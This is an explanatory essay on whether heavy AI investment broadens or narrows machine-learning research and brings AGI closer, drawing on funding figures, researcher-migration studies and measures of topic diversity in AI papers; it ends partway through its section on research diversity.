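# How large-scale AI investment shapes what machine-learning researchers work on, and whether it brings AGI closer

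## The argument and the terms it depends on

Investors and technology companies have been increasing their investment in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2012, when neural networks began to outperform older methods of recognising images. Investment grew faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. American AI companies raised about $12 billion from venture investors in 2016 and $209 billion in 2025, according to the mid-2026 edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor*, a quarterly report by a data firm and the American venture capital trade association. OpenAI and several of its competitors say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a skilled human.

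Whether large-scale investment brings AGI closer depends partly on how it changes research, and people who follow the field disagree about that. Some think it pays for more researchers, who try more ideas until one works. Others think it has moved most researchers onto one idea, the large language model, and left too few to look for anything else.

### The terms

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually refine with further training. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

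An architecture, such as the transformer, is the structure of a learning system as distinct from its size, its data and its training objective (the score that training pushes up, such as how well the network guesses the next word). A design includes the architecture, training objective, learning rule and kind of data, so a transformer that learned only by playing simulated games would share an LLM's architecture but not its design. A paradigm is a design that most of a field shares and builds on, and the LLM is the current one. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Scaling means improving a fixed design by adding compute, data and parameters.

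The step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a change of size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from a far larger slice of the internet, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. Both models used the transformer architecture, and OpenAI trained both to predict the next piece of text. Making GPT-3 a thousand times larger would not have changed that task. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) of Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, is a change of design. Given a film of a glass sliding off a table, a system that generates video has to predict every pixel of every shard. A JEPA system compresses the film into an abstract description, discards most of the detail, and predicts only how the description will change.

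The line between LLMs and other designs is blurry in practice. LLM developers now put their models through long runs of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks or mathematical proofs, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Transformer credits this step with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It changes the training objective, so on a strict reading it changes the design, though most people in the field would still call the result an LLM. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026, wants to train a system entirely on its own experience, with no human data, and nobody would call that an LLM. The number of designs someone counts therefore depends on where between these cases they draw the line.

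### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case that investment in research brings AGI closer runs as follows.

1. Investment brings people into machine learning and steers what they work on.
2. Those people spread over many designs.
3. Many of them aim at AGI.
4. A larger and wider search aimed at AGI finds a general architecture (one on which somebody can build an AGI) sooner than a smaller, narrower search would.

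Therefore investment brings AGI sooner.

Investors and commentators tend to assert these premises one at a time. A Wall Street Journal report by Kate Clark, carried by the Indian newspaper Mint in January 2026, described venture firms that had begun to fund research itself. Earlier startups had looked for ways to sell research done in universities and corporate laboratories. David Cahn of Sequoia Capital told Clark he was interested in the 22-year-old who will spend the next ten years "trying to find AGI". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander comes closest to the fourth premise. He writes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and that this is a reason to expect the next paradigm sooner than the field's past record suggests.

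The argument can fail in several ways, some more serious than others. If researchers do not spread out across different approaches, the newcomers will mostly refine a design that other people have already chosen. If few of them aim at AGI, the argument is weaker but can still hold, because somebody might find a general architecture while working on something else. The argument fails entirely if larger searches do not succeed sooner. The next design may depend on a few rare insights, or on steps that have to come one after another, and then ten times as many people might not find it much faster.

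The effect of investment on AI research also depends on where the researchers come from. Flapping Airplanes, a startup in the Mint article, recruits young people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a quantitative trading firm. Hiring would-be traders adds people to AI research, but would-be PhD students in machine learning may only have changed employer, to the detriment of universities. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, expects fewer people to take academic posts and thinks it may become harder to train the next generation.

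### The rival argument

The rival argument is that the same investment has delayed AGI if AGI needs a design that researchers have neglected in favor of LLMs. Investors prefer a design that already works and improves predictably as they spend more on it, and since 2022 that has been the LLM. Jobs, salaries and compute therefore go mostly to work on LLMs. This draws in some researchers who would otherwise have worked on other designs, and those designs never get enough people or compute for a fair test. The AI researcher François Chollet has made a similar complaint about the attention LLMs absorb.

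Google's laboratory DeepMind made its name with reinforcement learning systems, many of which played games. After OpenAI turned the transformer into a popular product, DeepMind and its sister laboratory Google Brain scrambled to catch up, according to Transformer. A competitor's commercial success was enough to turn a rich laboratory towards LLMs, even though it had a promising approach of its own. But Silver has now left DeepMind and raised over $1 billion to return to reinforcement learning, which supports the other side, since he could hardly have raised that much in a poorer field.

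The rival argument also depends on the premise that LLMs will not reach AGI by themselves, which the four-premise argument does not need. If they will, concentrating research on them does not delay AGI and probably brings it closer. LeCun is sure that scaling alone will not get to human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure, putting the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Even if ideas are missing, they might turn out to be additions to LLMs, in which case researchers are already working in roughly the right area.

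Both arguments could be partly right, because the share of researchers on other designs can fall while their number rises. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers, with 400 on LLMs and 100 on each of six other designs. Investment then expands the field to 10,000, with 8,200 on LLMs and 300 on each of the other six. Research diversity, which is how evenly research spreads over topics or designs, has fallen, with the share working outside LLMs down from 60% to 18%. But if a design needs 200 people for a proper test, the number of designs the field can test has risen from one to seven. The four-premise argument depends on this breadth of search, meaning the number of distinct designs that get enough people and compute for a proper test. Evidence that LLM papers dominate the conferences would therefore not refute the argument. A rising headcount would not prove it either, since 300 people without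 compute may not be able to test anything.

### Rate and direction

Money can change how many people do research, what they work on, what they aim at, and what equipment they have. Any of these can easily change without the others. A new doctoral scholarship can add a researcher. The heads of the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire AI experts, according to Mint, but such an offer moves an existing researcher from one employer's problems to another's without increasing the number of researchers. A founder who starts describing an old project as a step towards AGI has changed its declared aim and perhaps nothing else. A new data centre can let each experiment run larger or finish sooner without changing the people, topics or aims.

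Economists who study innovation separate the rate of research, meaning how much of it people do in a year, from its direction, meaning which problems and designs they work on. Headcount and equipment mostly affect the rate. People on both sides can accept that money has raised the rate of AI research, but they disagree about its direction. Direction matters because doubling the number of researchers brings AGI no closer if the new ones all work on designs that cannot become general.

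### Two routes to AGI

Investment could bring AGI sooner by scaling LLMs until they are general, or by funding the discovery of a different design. The four premises concern only the second possibility. Even if all four are false, investment might still bring AGI sooner if companies buy enough compute to scale LLMs to AGI.

Scaling still works, and an article in Transformer, mostly about people who doubt it, found little hard evidence that it will stop working any time soon. The doubters' case rests largely on how much experience today's systems need. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet it can still make mistakes that a human driver would not. LLMs are also limited because their parameters stay fixed after training. Both points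 give researchers a reason to look for a better design, though neither shows that one is within reach.

The two routes compete for the same researchers and compute, often inside one company. A researcher who spends the year on the next LLM is not testing JEPA. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, and any compute he uses is unavailable for its next LLM. Alexander, in the same essay for Astral Codex Ten, expects the leading labs not to pursue new paradigms as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. Work on LLMs can also help the search for new paradigms, because a company can use the chips it bought for LLMs to scale a promising new design quickly, and LLMs may come to do part of the searching.

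### How much money, and what it buys

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Together they made $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported that, after their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their plans at $720–740 billion at the end of October, at least 75% more than they spent in 2025.

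| Planned capital spending for 2026, $ billion | In January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figure is for the calendar year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), so it is comparable with the others. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the total for the five companies at $828 billion.

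Most of this spending buys data centres and the machines inside them, not research. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capital spending went on technical infrastructure, with about 65% of that going on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Researchers' salaries generally do not appear in such totals, because companies book them as running costs. Much of the equipment serves paying customers. The majority of Amazon's $220 billion goes to its cloud division, which rents out computing to other businesses, but some is spent outside that division. According to Fitzgerald, the cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital investments in the third quarter.

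Startup funding comes closer to paying for research. American AI startups raised a record $222 billion in 2025, by PitchBook's first count. The January edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) attributed 65.4% of all venture money to AI, which matches that count. The mid-year edition revised the 2025 total down to $209 billion. American AI companies broke the record in the first half of 2026 alone, raising $355.9 billion, or 86% of all venture money in the country.

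These totals overstate what reaches researchers. PitchBook-NVCA applies the AI label so broadly that it includes the payments company Stripe and the prediction market Polymarket. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in a single round, but investors had already committed $15 billion of that. The largest startups also spend heavily on compute, some of which they rent from the same big technology companies, so adding startup funding to capital spending would count some dollars twice.

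The money is also concentrated in a few companies. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of American venture funding in the first half of 2026, and in the third quarter 27 companies took about a third of all venture capital worldwide, according to Crunchbase figures in National Law Review's *Q3 2026*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose rounds dominated AI funding in the first half of the year, all build LLMs, though a few well-funded companies could in principle pursue different designs.

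## How money moves researchers

The argument's first premise is that investment brings people into machine learning and steers what they work on. The steering is easier to document, because there are good records of professors and new PhDs choosing companies over universities. It is harder to show that money drew in people who would otherwise have done something else. The success of neural networks after 2012 attracted investors and students at the same time, and some of those students would have come without the investors.

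### New PhDs

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. AI investment probably does not explain the whole increase, because other computer scientists were also moving into industry. *AI and Academia*, which uses a US survey of new PhDs, reports that the share of all computer science PhDs taking industry jobs rose from under 50% in 1996 to just over 65% in 2021.

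The move of new AI PhDs into industry has since stalled, according to data on first jobs in the United States and Canada from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics.

| New AI PhDs | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 134 | 153 | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 154 | 201 | 219 | 362 | 442 |
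| Industry's share | 49% | 67% | 70% | 77% | 65% |

Companies hired almost the same number in 2024 as in 2022, while the number taking academic jobs nearly doubled. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a brain drain from universities. The counts show that universities can still attract young researchers during a boom, but not which ones. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study based on the publication database OpenAlex, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. The number of academic hires can therefore rise even while universities lose their best young researchers.

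The same study found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. Part of that decline may be only apparent, because companies tend to recruit people who have just written unusually successful papers, and few people could repeat that success anywhere. Companies can also keep their best results secret. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI.

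### Professors

Companies have hired AI professors as well as students. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who had gone to work in business. They found 211 between 2004 and 2018, including one who left in 2004 and 40 who left in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Another 62 founded AI startups.

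A third of the 211 kept a university post alongside the new job, so their universities did not lose them entirely. But Gofman and Jin's search must have missed some departures, because LinkedIn covered only about 71% of the AI professors at four universities they checked.

Even 211 is a lot, because the average university in the study had only seven AI professors. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. Between 2005 and 2011, those leaving in a given year accounted for around 5% of the citations of all AI professors at the universities they left. By 2018, they accounted for almost 19%.

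When a professor joins Google, the number of researchers in the field stays the same. The professor may do more research, no longer having to teach or apply for grants, and the company gains more say over the topic. The university loses a teacher, and the effects of that loss take years to appear.

### Pay and compute

OpenAI paid its co-founder Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, which Gofman and Jin cite as an example of pay that universities cannot match. By January 2026, technology companies had made offers of more than $300 million.

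Meta, one of the companies bidding for researchers in 2025, hired Andrew Tulloch that October. Tulloch was a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. OpenAI hired two more of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, in January 2026. Mint reported that the startup was then seeking capital at a valuation of about $50 billion. Even a very well-funded company could not keep all its founders. All three men were already AI researchers, so their moves did not add anyone to the field.

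Bidding for famous researchers can still bring new people into the field indirectly. Flapping Airplanes, the startup that recruits would-be PhD students and traders, does so because it did not want to compete for stars. If enough companies do the same, high pay for stars will lead much of the industry to recruit from outside the field. This is plausible, but one company with 11 employees is thin evidence for it.

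Companies also attract researchers with compute. Gofman and Jin list it among the reasons professors leave, along with large datasets and the chance to reach many users with their work. Universities have fallen far behind on all three. In image recognition, the average industry model of 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one, according to the *Science* paper. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs, the chips that most AI research runs on, grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the national research computing platform could meet only 20% of it.

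Industry's share of the ten biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI judged notable, and universities produced one on their own. Researchers who want to study how the largest systems behave during training more or less have to work for or with a company that trains them.

Compute probably influences what researchers work on more than pay does. A highly paid researcher could in principle work on anything, whereas one who joins a company for its chips can run only the experiments that the company approves. This partly supports and partly weakens the four-premise argument, because the chips make it possible to test a new design at a large scale, but only if somebody inside the company wants to.

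### Company ties to universities

Researchers who stay in academia may still change what they do if they work with companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared academic, industrial and mixed teams in a sample of about 9,000 AI papers with published code. Purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers, and they worked quite differently from companies. Mixed teams chose research questions and working practices closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful.

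Working with companies seems to draw the academics in mixed teams toward industry's interests, and success gives them a reason to continue. The pattern could also arise because companies choose academic partners who already share their interests. Houssard's data show who wrote papers together, but they cannot separate the effect of a company's research grant from that of its data, its chips or the prospect of a job there. How far industry grants alone redirect university research therefore remains uncertain.

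### Students who leave, and students who choose

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a recruiting frenzy around neolabs, young private companies that put long-term AI research before products. Ben Spector, a co-founder of the neolab Flapping Airplanes, took leave from his Stanford PhD in September 2025 to run the company. His staff includes an 18-year-old high-school student, and another co-founder is a 21-year-old on a Thiel Fellowship, which pays students to drop out of college. Stefano Ermon, the Stanford computer scientist who worries about training the next generation, said he had not seen so much turnover in ten years of teaching. Ermon has himself raised $50 million for his own company.

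Many researchers suspect that investors will not be this generous for long. "It's now or never," Ermon told the newspaper. Some of those who left in 2025 and 2026 may therefore have left only a few years earlier than they would have anyway, in which case the lasting effect is smaller than it now appears.

A PhD student who leaves for a startup was already doing research, so the move adds little research time. An 18-year-old who skips both a bachelor's degree and a PhD could start full-time research about nine years earlier. People who do this get a narrower education, and nobody yet knows how they will do over a whole career.

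Many students also respond to the market when they choose a subject. The number of people finishing master's degrees in AI software and related subjects at American institutions rose 82% between 2022 and 2024, to about 95,000, according to Stanford HAI. That category is broad enough to include computer programming and applied mathematics, and most of these graduates will never do research. But such a large rise in two years suggests that enrollment in at least the shorter degrees responds quickly to a boom.

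The same boom has put other students off computer science. Enrolment in computer science majors at four-year American universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025, as AI tools took over some coding tasks and the market for entry-level programmers weakened. In 2026, teenagers read about enormous pay for a few AI researchers and poor prospects for new programmers. If the poor prospects influence them more, investment in AI could shrink the pool of potential researchers.

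Salaries also do little to attract researchers who cannot get a visa. Two thirds of the AI software master's graduates of 2024 were not American residents, and Stanford HAI expects numbers to fall because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign applicants. The United States had about 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, counting people who release datasets and models as well as those who write papers. On a twelve-month rolling average, arrivals exceeded departures by about 325 in 2022 and by only 26 in 2025, even though 2025 was a record year for investment. Immigration does not by itself increase the world's supply of researchers, but restricting it may reduce that supply if people who cannot reach an American laboratory take jobs that involve no research.

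### Why doubling the budget does not double the researchers

Venture investment in American AI companies was about 17 times larger in 2025 than in 2016, while the number of new AI PhDs in North America was only 2.2 times larger in 2024 than in 2016. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because much of the money bought compute and many AI researchers have no PhD in AI. Still, such a wide gap suggests that money increases the supply of researchers less easily than the supply of chips.

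When the American government spent more on research, a good part of the money went into higher pay for existing scientists, because most spending on research and development pays salaries and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found this effect in wage data, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work had much to do with defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves might be 30 to 50% too high, which would mean that roughly a quarter to a third of the research the money seemed to buy was higher wages.

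If a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, and its salary budget doubles from $200 million to $400 million, the effect depends largely on the supply of researchers.

| | Before | Few newcomers | Many newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary budget | $200 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Average pay | $200,000 | $333,000 | $222,000 |

If few newcomers are qualified, employers bid against one another for people already in the field, so headcount rises 20% and pay rises 67%. If many people outside the field can do the work and want to, headcount rises 80% and pay rises only 11%.

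Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of supply, e, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If e stays constant, doubling the salary budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)). An elasticity of about 0.36 gives the 20% increase, and one of about 5.6 gives the 80% increase. The number of researchers would double only if any number of people were willing to join at the old salary.

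AI probably falls between these cases, and where it falls depends on the researcher. A physicist or a good programmer can learn enough machine learning to be useful within a year or two, so the supply of ordinary researchers should respond fairly well to higher pay. But very few people have led the training of a frontier model, and higher salaries can't quickly produce more of them, so offers of $300 million are unsurprising.

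Goolsbee's reasoning also needs adjusting for compute. He could assume that salaries made up most research spending, but a large AI company also spends heavily on chips. If the company cannot find more researchers, it can give its existing ones more computing power. That may speed up their work considerably, but it doesn't widen the range of people and ideas.

Higher pay at LLM companies also makes research on other designs more expensive. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, in a criticism of federal technology spending, quotes Goolsbee's point that when government spending raised the pay of electrical engineers, computer manufacturers with no government money had to pay more too. Similarly, a small laboratory working on another AI design would have to pay its researchers more because LLM companies want to hire them, so the same budget would buy less research. University departments usually can't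 match the higher pay, though a laboratory with its own investors can.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, distinguishes subsidies for supply, which pay for training, from subsidies for demand, which pay employers to hire. Private investment in AI works almost entirely on the demand side. A company that pays for a student's PhD cannot stop a competitor from hiring the graduate, so it has little reason to pay for training beyond what it needs itself. Universities do seem to be expanding. Stanford HAI reports that computing faculty in the United States and Canada are projected to grow by 12%, from 6,683 in 2024–25 to 7,501 two years later, but this is far slower than the growth in investment.

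### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Money can also change what existing researchers work on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this takes, using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic, and scientists' decisions about whether to apply show how much funding would draw them away from what they would otherwise have studied. The paper concludes that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount.

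An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a shift of that size small in practice. At that rate, the $300 million that might hire one famous AI researcher would slightly shift the work of 300 medical scientists for a year.

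Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Those who won grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, LSE, 2019).

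Machine-learning researchers are probably cheaper to move to a new topic than medical scientists, who may need new animals, equipment and patients. Much of the code and mathematics of machine learning carries over from one topic to the next. Scientists can also ignore an offer of NIH funding, whereas a company can assign its employees to a project, and those who dislike it have to find another job. Myers's price is therefore a poor guide to what it costs Google to move its staff onto LLMs, but it may be a better guide to universities, where researchers still choose their own topics and a modest grant will rarely change a career.

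He found that scientists who took the targeted grants were productive enough that the extra output may have more than covered the cost of attracting them. Steering research can therefore be worth the money, but moving a field away from its favourite design is likely to be expensive and to require continued funding.

### Why the effect may last a generation

Education responds slowly to investment. Most of the people who finished a PhD in 2024 chose their subject around 2018 or 2019, well before ChatGPT, so that year's 442 graduates are almost no evidence of how the later investment affected students' choices. ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks before most PhD applications for autumn 2023 were due, so the first students who could respond to it in large numbers started in autumn 2024 and will finish around 2029 or 2030. Both outcomes in the imaginary field could therefore happen at different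 times. Headcount might be up 20% after a year and 80% after ten, if the money lasts long enough for students to believe it will continue.

Gofman and Jin offer the best available evidence on how losing professors affects later students. They followed 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI startups. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left in the preceding years and checked whether graduates founded fewer companies when that share was higher. They compared each university with its own past so that factors such as Stanford's closeness to Silicon Valley would not distort the result.

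The timing of the departures mattered. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders. The startups that graduates did create raised about 20% less early funding, a difference of $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin's explanation is that the earlier departures happened before the students arrived, so the students never had the chance to learn from those professors. The effect was larger for students with master's degrees and PhDs, and for departures of professors who worked on deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers.

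Gofman and Jin test several other explanations. Universities that lost professors enrolled no fewer PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships, which suggests that the best students did not go elsewhere. Trouble at the university also seems unlikely to have discouraged entrepreneurs in general, since graduates founded as many other software companies as before. Former professors could still have hired students who would otherwise have started companies, but Gofman and Jin think this unlikely because it should have affected the students those professors had taught.

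The study's main weakness as evidence about AGI is that it counts only startups. It would miss a graduate who did excellent research at DeepMind or became a professor. The results show that losing AI teachers changed what a later group of students went on to do. They support the idea that the present boom may reduce some of the teaching that produces the researchers it needs, but they do not show that it has reduced the amount or quality of AI research.

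The rest of the case for a generational effect is inference. People tend to keep using the methods they learned when young, and Myers's finding that scientists drift back after a grant is consistent with this. Someone who spends a PhD improving LLMs will probably find LLM questions the most natural to ask later. Today's students will also supervise the next ones, review their papers and sit on the committees that award their grants, so a preference picked up in 2025 could still influence the field in 2045. Nobody has yet followed a group of AI researchers long enough to measure this, and some of today's students will no doubt change course.

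Even if the inference is right, the academic part of the effect is slow. A student who began a PhD in 2024 might start supervising students in the early 2030s, and those students would finish about five years later. If AGI is only a few years away, these students will have little effect on when it arrives, because the researchers who matter are already working or, like the high-school student at Flapping Airplanes, have skipped the PhD. If AGI is decades away, the habits students are forming now could matter more than researchers moving between Meta and OpenAI.

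## Whether research has become broader or narrower

The argument's second premise is that the researchers brought in by investment work on many different designs. Most of the evidence comes from sorting published papers by topic or comparing their vocabulary. By these measures, AI research stopped becoming more diverse around 2017, and computer science papers have grown more alike. But the number of papers on subjects other than LLMs has also risen, and the premise depends more on that number than on their share of all papers.

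### How to measure diversity

Diversity has three parts. Variety is how many kinds of thing there are, balance is how evenly they share the total, and disparity is how different they are from one another. A field with ten topics has more variety than one with five, but its balance is poor if nearly everyone works on one of the ten, and its disparity is low if all ten are ways of prompting an LLM.

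Shannon entropy, a common measure, combines variety and balance. If pᵢ is the share of researchers who work on topic i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when everyone works on one topic and highest when every topic has an equal share. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of topics, which is the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same entropy. Simpson's index is the probability that two people picked at random work on different topics. *SciEvo* (2024), a dataset for studying how science develops, applies both entropy and Simpson's index to the subjects that papers cite.

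The table applies both measures to the imaginary field that grew from 1,000 researchers to 10,000, where a proper test of a design took 200 people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Designs with anyone working on them | 7 | 7 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| Effective number of designs | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Simpson's index | 78% | 32% |
| Researchers outside LLMs | 600 | 1,800 |
| Designs with at least 200 people | 1 | 7 |

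Both indices fall by more than half, even though the field can test more designs.

Neither index measures disparity, so both would have the same values as they do now even if the six smaller designs were all minor variants of the LLM. The Rao-Stirling index accounts for disparity by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results. Weitzman's measure adds up distances but ignores shares, so a field with one dominant topic and many small, unusual ones can still score well.

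### AI preprints before ChatGPT

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied measures of all these types to papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020. To identify the AI papers, they started with just under 89,000 in four categories, including machine learning and neural computing, then added papers from other categories if their abstracts used the same technical terms unusually often.

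To find topics, Klinger and colleagues used a program that links words appearing in the same abstracts and divides the resulting network into clusters. One cluster contains "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", and another contains "recurrent", "LSTM" and "RNN", terms for an older type of neural network. The program found 750 topics, of which they discarded 193, mostly strings of stock academic phrases. They then calculated diversity each year in nine ways, using three versions each of balance, Weitzman's measure and the Rao-Stirling index.

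Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. The pattern largely held when Klinger and colleagues chose the AI papers by citation, used a different topic model, and drew the same number of papers from each year, though diversity declined slightly at the end in some of those tests. Their charts plot each series relative to its own average and spread, so they don't show how large the changes were.

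The mix of topics also changed. Computer vision and language gained share, while symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, lost it. Statistical methods outside deep learning also lost share, but less. Topics became more closely connected. In a network that links topics appearing in the same papers, the average path between two topics fell from 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020.

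This is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title suggests. AI research was growing very fast, and 60% of the AI papers in the collection date from after 2018. If balance stays level in a field growing that quickly, most topics are probably gaining papers. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas a growing community explores. They also accept that some diversity may have little use, for instance when academics stick to old methods because they lack the skills or computers for new ones.

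### Companies and universities

If companies work on fewer topics than universities, their growing share of researchers could narrow the field. Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers with at least one company author to samples of 1,000 papers with none, and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on all nine measures.

The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies' research was less diverse in 15 of their 18 statistical models, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Three of those five also included an adjustment for each organisation, which makes the company effect hard to interpret because whether an organisation was a company did not change during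 the period.

In the other two models, the company effect is not dramatic. Institutions that publish more papers tend to cover more topics, so the effect can be expressed as a difference in paper count. Assuming the models use natural logarithms, a company's research was about as diverse as that of a university with 8% fewer papers in one model and 27% fewer in the other.

Research at some universities was as narrow as at the companies. After adjusting for size, the least diverse group included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. Elite American universities also work with companies the most, but that does not establish which influences the other.

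Houssard, who measured diversity with Shannon entropy over a different set of topics, also found academic papers more diverse than industrial ones in every field of AI.

Company funding seems to affect the breadth of research less than company employment does. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funding from the acknowledgements, so their funding figures are a lower bound, and compared the subjects the papers cited.

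| | Company-funded | Other funding | No funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Citations going to the ten most cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Average age of cited papers, 2018–2022 | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

Gnewuch and Ruas treat these differences as a sign that company-funded work is less diverse, and the order fits that view. But company-funded papers differ from papers with other funding by only two percentage points, so most of the concentration in these figures is common to the whole field. Company-funded papers also cited one another about 2% more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among papers with public funding and papers with none.

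Companies can still influence the field through work that others copy. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, after adjusting for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. But citation counts don't distinguish academics who follow Google's agenda from those who simply use its software.

### How alike computer science papers have become

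All these figures stop at 2022 or earlier. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2015 to 2025, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. It measures how much vocabulary pairs of papers share instead of using topics.

Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, starts by turning each paper into a list of scientific terms with the share of mentions that each term receives. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of term i in two papers, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the distance is

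D = √[½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

Suppose one paper splits its mentions equally between "transformer" and "attention", and another splits them equally between "transformer" and "robot". Each sum comes to 0.5, so the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. The distance ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Bekkerman and colleagues averaged it over 100,000 random pairs of papers for each discipline and year.

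Two random papers share very few terms, so the average distance between papers is close to 1 in every discipline. In computer science, it fell by 0.016 between 2015 and 2025, in almost a straight line. The decline was 0.00186 a year until 2022 and 0.00113 a year afterwards. The average hardly changed in mathematics and physics.

A fall of 0.016 is more significant than it looks, because near the top of the scale a small drop in distance can reflect a large proportional increase in shared vocabulary. In the simple case where two papers use some terms in identical proportions and have no others in common, a distance of 0.98 means they share 4% of their vocabulary, and a distance of 0.964 means they share 7%. On that rough conversion, the overlap between two random computer science papers has nearly doubled.

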